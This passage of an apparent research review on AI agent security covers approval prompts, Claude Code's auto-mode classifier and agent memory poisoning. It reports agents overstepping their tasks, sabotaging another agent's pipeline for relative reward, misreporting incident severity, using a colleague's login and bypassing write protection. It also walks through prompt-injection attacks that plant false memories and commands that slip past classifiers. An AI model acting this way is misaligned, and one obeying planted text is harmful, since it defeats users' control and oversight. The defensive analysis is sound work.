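The same study found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Claude Code partly compensated by stopping to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is useful, but it is not a safeguard against an attacker, because the model decides when to ask.

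Developers describe themselves as more careful than the test results suggest. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The gap probably exists both because people overestimate their diligence and because the paid testers cared less about code that wasn't theirs.

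Of the respondents, 76.6% also said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 98.1% said they are more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. This protects integrity better than confidentiality, because a web request that leaks data can look like an ordinary read.

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, rating how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

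These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk of using either mode. The gap could come from how sessions were flagged. If a blocked attempt is enough to get a session flagged, for instance, auto mode would have many flagged sessions in which nothing bad happened, which would lower its percentage. Users also chose their own mode, perhaps according to the kind of work they were doing. The result agrees with the tester study but would be weak evidence on its own.

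### How far the 89% carries

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to justify a change to it. The testers had no data or reputation at stake, so 13.6% is probably too low for a developer watching over a live database, although knowing that they were being evaluated should have raised the figure. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used. If there were only a few dozen, the 89% is based on far fewer independent observations than 1,053.

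According to Anthropic's engineering account, the classifier is a large improvement for people who had switched off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. The August announcement still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

The commands in the study were clearly dangerous, and classifiers do worse on subtler ones. Anthropic's engineers tested an earlier version of the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what an employee wanted, and it missed 17%. In most of the misses they examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated a loosely related remark as consent. For example, a user who said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, hadn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. In a separate test with synthetic attacks, the safety company Apollo Research found that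 the classifier missed 12%, which fell to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

An independent test gave much worse results. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, used 128 maintenance tasks, many of them deliberately vague. One task is to delete stale files from old experiments, with no mention that only the user's own files may be deleted. Claude Code's checker approved 13 of the 24 out-of-scope actions that its agent proposed, or 54%. The checker in Alibaba's Qwen Code approved 80%, and the one in OpenAI's Codex 93%. Claude Code's checker blocked 46% of the out-of-scope actions and 37% of the legitimate ones, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in this sample.

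Most of these errors weren't failures of judgement. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the tools had returned. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the rule and resubmitted the same actions, Claude Code's misses on them fell from 67% to 8%, and its false blocks fell from 42% to 2%. (The first figure differs from 54% because the checker's decisions vary between runs.)

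A good argument for keeping a person involved somewhere is that the user usually knows whose files the task is about, and no classifier can determine that from a request that doesn't mention it. But the user can specify this once at the start, and a later prompt that shows only a file name wouldn't remind anyone of it.

### Injections and harmless-looking commands

The August announcement also reports that an outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested indirect prompt injection. The company wrote 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and ran each one 10 times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

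Most of the protection comes from the models themselves. With every permission check switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers three models at 720 attempts each, two of 2,160 attempts succeeded, and a classifier that did nothing would still have had roughly a one-in-seven chance of a perfect score of no successful attacks. Results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol better show what an automated reviewer can add. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's own reviewer switched on.

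Zero successful attacks in 720 attempts is still consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.4%, by the 3/*n* bound, or up to about 4% if the ten runs of each scenario added no information. Trajectory Labs had also optimized the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and an attacker who could practise against auto mode would presumably do better. The test didn't include human approval, so it doesn't show how auto mode compares with human review.

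Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that approval fatigue is real and that the classifier is better than constant clicking, but objects that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands and that such strong claims about prompt injection need more independent confirmation. Willison also gives an example in which the instructions for third-party software tell the agent to download the model files with a small helper program before it runs the tests. The helper is malicious and sends out all the data it can find, but the command that starts it looks like ordinary preparation. Willison doesn't see how any version of auto mode could catch this, and would rather run agents so that they can't reach data or tools that could do harm.

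A human reviewer would also have trouble judging a command from its text alone. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) describes an agent that proposes a standard pair of commands to clean up a project and rebuild it. A file inside the project defines what "clean" means, so the same cleanup command deletes temporary files in one project and the source code and its history in another.

Wu and colleagues hid file-destroying behaviour in this way in 102 tasks and tested six existing protection systems. Harm occurred in 35.3% to 94.1% of the tasks, depending on the system. One of the six was auto mode, but with other companies' models as both agent and classifier. Their own system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and gives a reviewing model a short report of what changed. With Caper, harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks, and it blocked only 1% of matching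 tasks in which the same command was harmless.

Caper works because its trial run happens in a copy, where software can restore deleted files. It disables outside network access during the run, since data that has left can't be recalled. The same approach could let the mail assistant test reorganizing the mailbox but not sending a message, so a person or system has to judge each message before it goes out.

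### Requests that people can judge

People had an easier job in Yan's study than in Anthropic's. The 113 participants, who had no software background, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were part of the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. Every request was in plain language and named the data, the recipient or the amount.

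Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, varied the approval prompt itself. In one example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injected note makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into a report, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all fine. The request breaks the user's rule only because of where the file's contents came from, which an ordinary approval prompt doesn't show.

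The study's 80 volunteers made 960 decisions, with each person using one of four prompt designs. The first was a conventional prompt with a short description. The second added the exact details of the call. The third added the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's earlier steps. The fourth organized the same facts around the action's consequence, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.

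| Study and type of request | Share of requests that were bad | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: shell command, after 50 or more prompts | One per session | About 5% |
| Anthropic: shell command, early in a session | One per session | About 17% |
| Hossain and colleagues: short description | Half | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues: exact details | Half | 56.7% |
| Hossain and colleagues: instructions and full log | Half | 67.5% |
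| Hossain and colleagues: statement of consequence | Half | 75.8% |
| Yan: plain language, every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

The studies aren't directly comparable. People who often see bad requests watch more closely for them, and bad requests are rare outside a laboratory, so the higher figures are probably too optimistic for everyday use. In Hossain and colleagues' study, changing only the prompt raised refusals of bad requests from 45% to 76%. Approval of legitimate requests fell only from 92% to 86%, so people weren't refusing everything. Most of the gain came from showing more facts. The increase from the log to the statement of consequence was small enough to be chance.

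Better prompts take longer to read. The median decision took 16 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33 seconds with the statement of consequence. At that rate, fifty of the better prompts would take nearly half an hour, and few people would do that every day.

However, giving people fewer prompts doesn't necessarily make them more careful. In a second version of Yan's study, a model approved the routine actions and left ten for participants to decide, including all seven that went too far. Participants blocked 53.9% of those seven, no better than people who decided on all 18. This suggests that shortening an already short list of prompts gains little, but it doesn't contradict the decline Anthropic reported, because both groups had far fewer than 50 prompts to tire them.

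Some of what Yan counts as failures may not have been mistakes either. Of the participants who decided on every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, while only 35% let it read private messages. Nobody had asked for the call, but many travellers might welcome it.

A third group in the study set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved each action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the request came up, and then they usually said yes. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran. Yan's data don't show why this group was more lenient. They felt no less in control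 than the others, so a user's sense of control is a poor measure of protection.

Readable prompts can still mislead users when the agent writes the explanation. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with agents that an attacker had already compromised, on tasks such as choosing a job candidate or handling mail. Only 8.6% noticed the deception. Technical experts sometimes did worse than others because they trusted the agent's process and looked less at the content. Warnings worked best when they interrupted the work and were quick to verify. An approval prompt should therefore take the recipient, the attachment and its origin from the harness's own record of the call, because an attacker who has compromised the agent can also control how it describes the request.

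### The guarantee, and when to ask

An approval prompt can guarantee that the mail assistant sends no message until the user has accepted its exact text, attachments and recipient. The guarantee holds even if an attacker controls everything the model writes. It assumes that the harness builds the prompt from the actual call, sends exactly what it displayed, and gives the assistant no other way to send anything.

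The user probably wants a stronger guarantee, that the agent never sends a message they would have objected to. An approval prompt can't guarantee this because it relies on a person noticing the problem. As with the classifier, there are only measured rates of how often that happens.

An assistant that asks for approval more often is not always safer. Suppose one assistant asks before sending each of sixty messages a day, another never asks but can send only to ten addresses fixed in the harness, and neither has any other way to send data out. The first ranks as safer on most scales. But a stranger who wants the user's files can get them from the first if the user carelessly approves a single message, perhaps around the fiftieth prompt. The second can't send the stranger anything. The first is safer against a forged invoice addressed to the accountant, if the accountant is one of the ten,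 because an attentive user might catch it and the second assistant would send it without asking.

A developer can let the assistant send routine messages to known addresses without approval and have it ask only before it sends a file to someone new. That might mean two or three prompts a day. In Anthropic's usage study, only 0.8% of agents' tool calls appeared to be irreversible, so an agent that asked only about those would seldom interrupt anyone. However, Claude estimated that share, and a web request that leaks a file may not look irreversible, so a developer would still need enforced limits on where data can go.

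Protection also depends on how much each answer permits. Approving a whole plan, like an endorsement in Prudentia, permits a lot with one answer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes two systems that use plan approval. ACE asks for one decision on an abstract plan instead of prompting at each step, and Devin has the user check the plan first and the finished code change later. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people do engage with plans. But approving a plan limits the agent only if the harness then refuses any step outside it. Otherwise, an injection that arrives after the approval can make the agent do something the user didn't approve.

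## What changes when an agent runs without being asked?

An approval prompt only helps if somebody is there to answer it. A user-triggered agent runs only when a person asks it to, so somebody is usually there. A standing agent starts by itself, on a schedule or in response to an event such as a new email.

Suppose the mail assistant has two versions with the same model, tools and credentials. The user-triggered version waits for a request, such as "forward the printing firm's March invoice to the accountant." The standing version runs every half hour with the instruction "check the inbox and deal with anything that needs attention." A guarantee that depends only on tools and credentials is the same for both. But a request supplies four things that make attacks harder, and the standing version has to do without them or get them some other way.

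### What a request supplies

A request gives the harness a current purpose to check actions against. The fixed plans in Dongol's proofs come from the user's request. A planner can derive a search, an address lookup and one message from the invoice request, but very little from "deal with anything that needs attention", because the work depends on what mail arrives.

The problem is that the instruction is broad, not that it runs on a schedule. A standing instruction to display a summary at seven every morning fixes the plan as firmly as a typed request would. A typed request to "sort out my inbox" gives the planner hardly more detail than the half-hourly instruction does.

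A person who asks an agent to do something is likely to be watching. They can answer its questions, notice an odd remark in its reply and correct the agent straight away. When a scheduled run goes wrong, the agent may not produce a reply that would alert anyone.

A request usually starts a bounded session too. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) explain that this simplifies safety: if an agent retains nothing between tasks, its designer only has to show that the current prompt is clean and the current tool calls are authorized. That is no longer enough once saved notes, permissions or unfinished tasks carry over. Ding and colleagues define an always-on agent by this persistence, whether or not it runs continuously, so the term covers a user-triggered assistant with long-term memory but not a scheduled one that retains nothing.

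Finally, the user chooses when a user-triggered assistant runs. It reads a stranger's email only if a request happens to retrieve it, which is why the EchoLeak attacker repeated the same instructions under many headings. A standing assistant that reads all new mail will open the message within half an hour, so the attacker can time the email to be read at three in the morning, when the user is probably asleep.

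Planted text can also take effect later. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026), which analyses attacks on always-on agents, distinguishes three triggers. A harmless request from the owner may retrieve the text, the agent's own loop may bring it up, or an outside mechanism, such as a system timer or a login script, may start it without the agent. In the last case, the harness has no tool call to check.

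### OpenClaw's heartbeat

OpenClaw is an open-source framework for personal agents that became popular in early 2026. It connects a model to messaging apps, files and the web, and wakes it regularly with what it calls a heartbeat. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, describe how this worked in the version of January 24, 2026:

1. **The scheduled turn.** A scheduler sends the model a prompt, every 30 minutes by default. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026), the documentation from that month, the prompt told the model to read a file of standing tasks, consider outstanding work and sometimes check on its human during the day. The software sent this text as a user message.
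2. **The shared session.** The turn runs in the same session as the user's conversation. Anything the agent reads, such as mail or a news feed, enters the context that the model will use for the user's next request.
3. **The suppressed reply.** If nothing needs attention, the model replies with a fixed all-clear code and the software discards the reply. The chat window doesn't show the prompt or the tool calls either, so the user sees nothing at all.
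4. **The write to long-term memory.** The agent may later copy what it read into a memory file that it loads in new sessions. It might do so because the user asks it to save the day's findings. In some configurations, the software also prompts a save before it condenses a long conversation.

The saved note may not record where a claim came from. In Zhang and colleagues' example, an email that seems to come from a coworker recommends a particular version of some software. The user never reads the email. Days later, the user asks the agent to install the software, and the agent picks that version, treating the recommendation as its own knowledge.

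### False claims on a simulated social network

This route doesn't require hidden instructions, and Zhang and colleagues tested it with plain false claims. They built MissClaw, an isolated copy of Moltbook, a discussion site used mostly by AI agents. Five OpenClaw agents, all running Claude Haiku 4.5 but with different personalities, read planted posts during heartbeats. Across nine scenarios, some posts recommended a software version with a known security hole, some praised the riskier of two invented financial products, and some cited research papers that don't exist. Each agent's user then made an ordinary request on the same subject.

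In the first test, the request came in the same session. When a moderator had written the post and all the comments agreed with it, the agent with the "Bold" personality acted on the false claim in 61% of runs. The five agents averaged about 47%, and the "Skeptical" agent was misled in 17%. Agreement in the comments mattered more than the author's rank. This helps attackers, who can open extra accounts more easily than they can become moderators.

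In the second test, the user asked the agent to save what it had learned and then started a new session. After a casual suggestion to "jot down anything interesting from today", agents saved the false claim in 27% of runs and later acted on it in 18%. After an explicit request to review the session and save useful findings to the memory file, they saved it in 91% and acted on it in 76%. Access to web search during the later task reduced this last figure from 76% to 42%.

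These high figures come from runs in which a heartbeat sent the agent to one particular post and the user then told it to save its findings. Without a request to save, none of the false claims reached long-term memory. When the planted post was one of 20, agents told to save their findings saved the false claim in 29% of runs and acted on it in 18%. Those rates are still high, given that the attacker only had to publish a post. The study had no comparison group in which a user asked the agent to read the same post, so it doesn't measure how much the heartbeat added.

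OpenClaw has also changed since then. After a February bug report, a code change titled *fix(heartbeat): prune transcript for HEARTBEAT_OK turns* made it remove a heartbeat from the session transcript if the heartbeat ended in the all-clear code, an empty reply or a duplicate. The stated purpose was to stop uninformative exchanges from filling up the context. The change should also remove much of what the first test measured, because a post the agent read during a quiet heartbeat would be gone before the user's next message. Zhang and colleagues didn't repeat their tests on the fixed version, so their percentages don't apply to it.

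They argue that the shared session remains a risk. They are right at least about heartbeats that end in an alert, because those stay in the transcript. Cutting the transcript also doesn't undo anything the agent has already written to a file.

Heartbeats still run in the user's main session by default, according to OpenClaw's current documentation, *Heartbeat*. Users can enable an option to start a fresh session each time. The code change that added this option in March, George Zhang's *Heartbeat* (2026), cites lower cost as the benefit, since each heartbeat uses 2,000 to 5,000 tokens instead of about 100,000.

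The default prompt is narrower than in January. It tells the model not to infer tasks from old conversations, and users who want regular inbox checks have to create separate scheduled jobs. However, the software still saves some silent results for the user's next turn, and the agent can rewrite a checklist that the software adds to every heartbeat prompt. An attacker who got the agent to add instructions to that checklist would have them sent to the model every half hour.

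### The same inbox, with and without a user

In July 2026, the same team ran the missing comparison in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They gave agents the same inboxes, tools and memory, and varied whether a scheduler or a user started the run. Each inbox contained ordinary mail and one hostile message. An attack counted as a complete success only if the agent wrote a false memory to permanent storage, nothing the user could see revealed this, and the memory changed the agent's response to a request in a later session.

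The team trained a small language model by trial and error against an imitation agent, then used it to write the hostile messages. It got one attempt at each real target. GPT-5.4, MiniMax, Grok and DeepSeek ran in OpenClaw, while the two Claude models ran in a similar agent built with Anthropic's software. The table covers 56 test cases.

| Model | False memory written: scheduled | False memory written: user asked | Complete success: scheduled | Complete success: user asked |
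|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.4% | 94.6% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 51.8% | 71.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 80.4% | 71.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 94.6% | 98.2% | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96.4% | 89.3% | 91.1% | 76.8% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 96.4% | 96.4% | 75.0% | 42.9% |

On average, agents wrote the false memory in 92% of scheduled runs and 87% of runs that a user requested. The attack succeeded completely in 81% of scheduled runs but only 56% of requested ones. Most of that gap comes from concealment, because an agent that answers a user often mentions what it has done, while a scheduled run may end without any message. MiniMax-M2.5 shows the largest gap because it tends to include its reasoning in its replies, which exposed the attack when there was a user to read them. Only Sonnet 4.6 also wrote the false memory far less often when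 a user had requested the run.

The team repeated the test with GPT-5.4 in two other agent systems. Scheduled attacks succeeded completely in 80.4% of cases on NanoClaw and 82.1% on Hermes Agent. The Hermes result suggests that fresh sessions alone don't prevent these attacks, because Hermes already starts one for every scheduled job. This keeps a hostile email out of the user's conversation, but the scheduled session and the user's session use the same memory files.

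These rates are probably higher than they would be for an arbitrary false memory. Zhang and colleagues started with 200 candidate cases and kept the 108 in which a memory placed directly in GPT-5.4's storage changed its behaviour. The hostile mail also started in the inbox, so it never had to pass a spam filter. The comparison between scheduled and requested runs should be less affected, because both used the same cases.

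Existing defences did poorly. A detector that inspected each incoming email missed 92% of the attacks. Adding "tell me what you checked and what actions you took" to the user's request worked better, and the attacks' complete success rate fell to 1.8% on OpenClaw. The agent still wrote the false memory in 67.9% of cases, but the user had a chance to notice and delete it.

A harness could send a similar report after each scheduled run, using its own log of memory writes so that the model can't leave anything out. But if the agent ran every half hour, the user would receive 48 reports a day unless the harness sent one only when something had changed.

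### Attacks that wait

Delayed attacks don't require a standing agent. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., May 2026) tested six models with documents that users had supplied themselves. Each document was written to plant an invented fact about the user, such as that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain server. GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the false preferences and beliefs.

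The team then tested planted notes meant to change an agent's actions. When a later task was on the same subject, the memory system retrieved the note in 94% to 98% of cases, and agents acted on a retrieved note in 60% to 89%. When the task was unrelated, retrieval fell to 13% to 18%. The full sequence, from document to wrong action, succeeded in 3% to 66% of related tasks, depending on the model.

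Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted best, storing only 6.5% of the notes meant to change its actions, but in the July study it stored 73% of the false memories during scheduled runs. The two set-ups differ in many ways, so the attacks don't explain all of the gap. Even so, a low rate against one attack is weak evidence of how well a model will resist the next. Defences that work against one attack can also fail against another. With an optimized warning in its prompt, another model, Kimi-K2.6, stored only 6.2% of false preferences, but attacks adapted to that warning raised the rate back up to 64.6%.

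*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li et al., 2026) compared immediate and delayed attacks on seven models, using 1,896 simulated cases. Malicious instructions succeeded in 8.8% of cases when they had to take effect within one request, and in 27% to 39% when they could take effect in a second request, depending on whether the text had stayed in the conversation, in memory or in a saved skill. The success rate for false facts rose from 14% to between 41% and 69%. A test that ends after one request can therefore miss most of the risk from an agent that keeps information between requests.

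In one of their cases, a planted note had become part of a saved skill for finding places on a map. When the user later asked for nearby coffee shops, the agent first asked for the identifier of a private code repository and the name of a collaborator. The user, played by a model, supplied both. The agent gave the collaborator access to the repository and then listed the coffee shops. The user's answers had helped the attack but had not authorized it.

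Time offered limited protection. As the test grew to 20 interactions, the success rate of false facts fell from 63% to 41% when they were in the conversation, but only from 69% to 63% when they were in saved skills. Planted text also stayed in storage when a new session started. With Qwen3.5-Plus, 41% of the malicious instructions that had reached memory worked at the first opportunity, and 86% had worked after a second opportunity in a fresh session.

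### How exposure adds up

A standing agent also gives attackers more attempts, because it reads more. Let *p* be the chance that one outside message leads to a successful attack, and *n* the number of outside messages the assistant reads in a month. If every message has the same *p* and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Here *p* covers all outside mail, most of which is harmless. If one message in a hundred is hostile and one hostile message in ten works, *p* is 0.1%. Suppose the user-triggered assistant reads only the messages that its user's requests turn up, about 150 a month, while the standing assistant reads all 1,500:

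- 150 messages: 1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰ ≈ 14%
- 1,500 messages: 1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 78%

When *p* is small, the result depends almost entirely on *n* × *p*, so reading ten times as much mail cancels out the benefit of a model that is ten times harder to fool. With *p* at 0.01%, the standing assistant is back at 14%. Running longer has the same effect as reading more mail, and at the original 0.1% even the user-triggered assistant reaches about 84% over a year.

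Real attacks tend to succeed or fail together, because attackers send the same text many times and the assistant's model and instructions stay the same. In the most extreme case, either all 1,500 messages succeed or none do, and the chance of any success in the month is only 0.1%. But if they do succeed, the same attack probably also works in the inboxes of other people with the same assistant. The expected number of successes is 1.5 a month whether or not the attacks are independent.

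If each message has a 0.1% chance of success but nothing is known about how the outcomes are related, the chance of at least one success is between 0.1% and 15% for 150 messages, and between 0.1% and 100% for 1,500. The 14% and 78% figures illustrate how exposure grows as the agent reads more messages, but they aren't forecasts.

The chance that an attack succeeds, *p*, also changes as attackers learn. In the July study, five kinds of handwritten attack never got a false memory into GPT-5.4, while the trained attacker did so in 96% of scheduled runs. One success can also raise the chance of the next, for example by planting a note that the attacker's address belongs to a trusted supplier.

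### Which protections survive

Limits on tools and credentials work just as well when nobody is watching. A standing assistant without a send tool still can't send mail, and one restricted to a fixed list of recipients still can't write to anyone else. The developer does have to check for tools that matter more in a standing agent, such as those that can create system timers or edit login scripts. An attacker can plant text that gets the assistant to use these tools to start programs outside the harness, where none of the harness's limits apply.

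A rule that the user must approve every message can also be enforced if the harness holds each message until the user returns. This delays messages, and a queue of requests every morning can cause approval fatigue. If the developer lets scheduled runs skip the prompt to avoid these problems, user approval is no longer guaranteed.

The harness can still check an agent's actions against a purpose, but only to the extent that the standing instruction is specific. The developer can replace "deal with anything that needs attention" with several narrow jobs, each with its own tools. One job might file invoices in a folder, with no web access and no send tool. Another might draft replies to meeting requests for the user to send later. The harness can then enforce each job's purpose, but the assistant can no longer handle anything its developer didn't foresee.

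Separate sessions help if the memory is separate too. The harness could let scheduled runs read the main memory but write only to their own file, which the user's sessions never load automatically. Text from a scheduled run then couldn't reach a later conversation automatically, even if an attacker controlled everything the model wrote, provided that the two kinds of session share no other writable file and the software doesn't pass silent results along. The assistant would also forget anything useful it learned overnight unless the user imported it. Zhang and colleagues propose isolated heartbeats and source labels for memories in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, but didn't test either.

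Labelled memory is less restrictive. Ding and colleagues list six things a system should know about each stored item:

- what permits it to influence an action
- which users, tasks or tools may use it, and for how long
- whether anyone can revise it
- where it came from
- whether the system can undo it and the decisions based on it
- whether it is evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act

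For the mail assistant, a sentence from a stranger's email might be labeled as external, usable only as evidence and due to expire after 30 days. The harness could let the assistant quote the sentence in a summary but prevent it from influencing the choice of recipient. This extends information-flow control across sessions, but only if the label stays attached whenever the agent condenses or rewrites its notes.

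An alternative that takes fewer resources is to have a second model check each proposed write to memory. This can usefully reduce successful attacks, but it doesn't guarantee that every attack will be blocked. When Li and colleagues tested a monitor that inspected incoming text and proposed writes to memory and skills, the average attack success rate across four models fell from 31.8% to 16.4%.

### Authority that expires

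A user's request also limits how long the agent's authority lasts. Once the user-triggered assistant has forwarded the invoice, it has no further reason to send mail. A standing assistant's authority continues until somebody ends it, which people forget to do. Ding and colleagues warn that a stored credential can grant access long after the user meant it to lapse.

The developer can put an end date in the credential itself. Suppose the mail server issues a sending token that expires at the end of March 31. After that, the assistant can't send mail with it, whatever an attacker makes the model write. This guarantee holds only if the server checks the date, the harness holds no other credential for sending, and the assistant can't renew the token itself. A shorter-lived token can limit the assistant's authority to the job, for example by permitting one message to the accountant within ten minutes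 of an approved task.

An expiry date on a token reduces the total number of attacks but does not stop those that come before it. A standing assistant that reads 1,500 messages a month would read 18,000 over a year, but with a token that lasts one month, it could send mail only while reading the first 1,500. If the user renews the token every month without thinking, the exposure is the same as with a token that lasts all year. Renewal is another approval prompt, and it is more useful if it lists what the assistant has sent since the previous prompt.

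An assistant's stored notes need expiration dates separate from the access token's. A hostile message might cause the assistant to save a note in March, and the token might expire before the assistant acts on it. If the user renews the token in June, the note will still be there and the assistant could then act on it.

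## What stops an agent from exceeding its task when nobody attacks it?

An agent can do damage without any attacker. Suppose the user asks the mail assistant to clear out old newsletters. One shop sends newsletters and receipts from the same address, and the assistant deletes everything from that address, including two years of receipts. No message contains a hidden instruction, and the mail server accepts every deletion because the assistant's credential allows it.

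### Permission and authorization

The credential permitted the assistant to delete any message, but the user had authorized it to delete only newsletters. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) describes this gap with two sets. *P* contains every action the software permits, and *D* is the subset of *P* that the agent's instructions assign to it. An agent oversteps when it changes something through an action in *P* but outside *D*. Access control enforces *P*, but only instructions, reviews and convention hold the agent to *D*.

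An agent's permissions normally exceed what its task requires, because administrators grant permissions to roles and seldom change them, while assignments belong to single tasks and can change every hour. A service account for a software release system may be able to cancel any job in the project, even though the agent's current ticket covers one pipeline. Employees also have broader permissions than their tasks require, and companies manage this through process. Kanchi gives the example of an engineer who restarts another team's service without being asked, which counts as an incident even if the system accepted the command.

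### Two agents with written assignments

Kanchi tested whether agents keep to the resources assigned to them. In each run, two copies of the same model worked on shared infrastructure. Each had a written record of which resources were its own, but could technically also act on the other's. Nobody attacked the agents or told them to interfere with each other. In one simulation, each agent had to get a software release through its own pipeline before a deadline, using a shared pool of machines. In another, each needed a shared escalation slot to resolve a security incident. Ordinary code, not a model, counted the oversteps.

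The main experiment used the release simulation and varied three things while the tools, permissions and task stayed the same. The reward depended either on the agent's own result or on its result relative to the other agent's. The prompt either listed actions on the other agent's pipeline as options or left them out. It also either stated what those actions would achieve or didn't. With *S* for the agent's own score and *S′* for the other's, both out of 100, the relative reward was

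*R* = 50 + (*S* − *S′*)/2

An agent that fails while the other succeeds gets a reward of 50 + (0 − 100)/2 = 0. If the failing agent cancels one of the other agent's jobs, the other agent's score, *S′*, falls to 0 and the failing agent's reward rises to 50, although it has completed none of its own work.

The table shows how many runs out of 52 had an overstep. The "not listed" rows combine two sets of 52 runs, so their figures are out of 104.

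| Reward | Actions on the other agent's pipeline | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own result | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Listed with their effect | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Relative | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Relative | Listed | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Relative | Listed with their effect | 18 | 52 | 48 |

In every row of the table, the agents had the tools to interfere, so permission alone didn't produce the oversteps. Kanchi concludes that the oversteps depend on how the software presents the available actions. The table fits that conclusion, but leaving an action off a list doesn't block it. By the 3/*n* bound, zero oversteps in 52 runs is still consistent with a rate of nearly 6%. In an earlier test with the incident simulation, GLM-5 overstepped in one of ten runs with the actions unlisted, although Kanchi's text says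 that no model did.

Most of the oversteps came from agents that were losing a contest and had a shortcut available, so these aren't rates for everyday use either. The agent that started behind never finished its own release in 1,247 runs, though it could have with perfect play.

Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, didn't overstep in any of 100 runs. But only 20 of those runs, ten per model, used the version of the incident test in which Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 each overstepped nine times out of ten. With so few runs, each newer model's true rate on that version could be as high as about 26%. The newer models cited harm or unfairness to the other agent in about 88% of their refusals, and mentioned whose resource it was in only about 28%. A model that holds back mainly to avoid harm might still overstep when the action looks harmless, as deleting the shop's mail probably did.

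### Enforcing the assignment

Kanchi then tried two defences in the incident simulation, testing each in 40 runs per model. One was a reference monitor that refuses any action on a resource not assigned to the agent requesting it. The other was a smaller model that reads the proposed call and the assignments, then allows or denies it.

With no defence, Sonnet 4.5 overstepped in 27 of 40 runs, and in 15 of them the other agent missed a deadline it could have met. DeepSeek overstepped in 24 runs, with 14 missed deadlines, and GLM-5 in 3, with none. The monitor and the judging model each blocked every overstep, with no missed deadlines under the monitor and one under the judging model.

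The monitor refuses exactly the actions that the experiment counts as oversteps, so its overstep count would stay at zero however many runs Kanchi added. The judging model's count was also zero, but that is a measured rate from a test with unusually clear assignments.

Kanchi argues that real systems can't match permissions to individual tasks, but the monitor comes close. The account behind it has broad permissions, but the monitor allows only actions on assigned resources, so the agent's effective permissions are about as narrow as its assignment. This works because the assignment is written in a form that software can check. "Clear out old newsletters" isn't in that form, but the harness could turn it into a list of messages for the user to confirm, and then refuse to delete anything else.

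Even a perfect monitor can't prevent all harm. In the incident simulation, an agent could exaggerate the severity of its own incident and take the shared slot from the other agent. Neither defence stopped this, because the agent was acting within its assignment, and it caused the one missed deadline under the judging model. The monitor guarantees that no agent changes another's incident, but it can't check whether an agent reports its own incident honestly.

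### Overreach in ordinary coding work

Agents also exceed their tasks when they have no competitor. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut off 100 real coding sessions partway through. A model then played the user and made up the tool results, while the model under test continued as the agent. Three models (Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro) each continued all 100 sessions in three scenarios, for a total of 900 audits.

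| Scenario | What counted as overreach | Rate across the three models |
|---|---|---|
| The user only asks questions | Creating, editing or deleting files | 6–31% |
| The agent's login fails, and a colleague's is within reach | Using the colleague's login | 1–6% |
| A file the task needs is write-protected | Getting around the protection | 87–94% |

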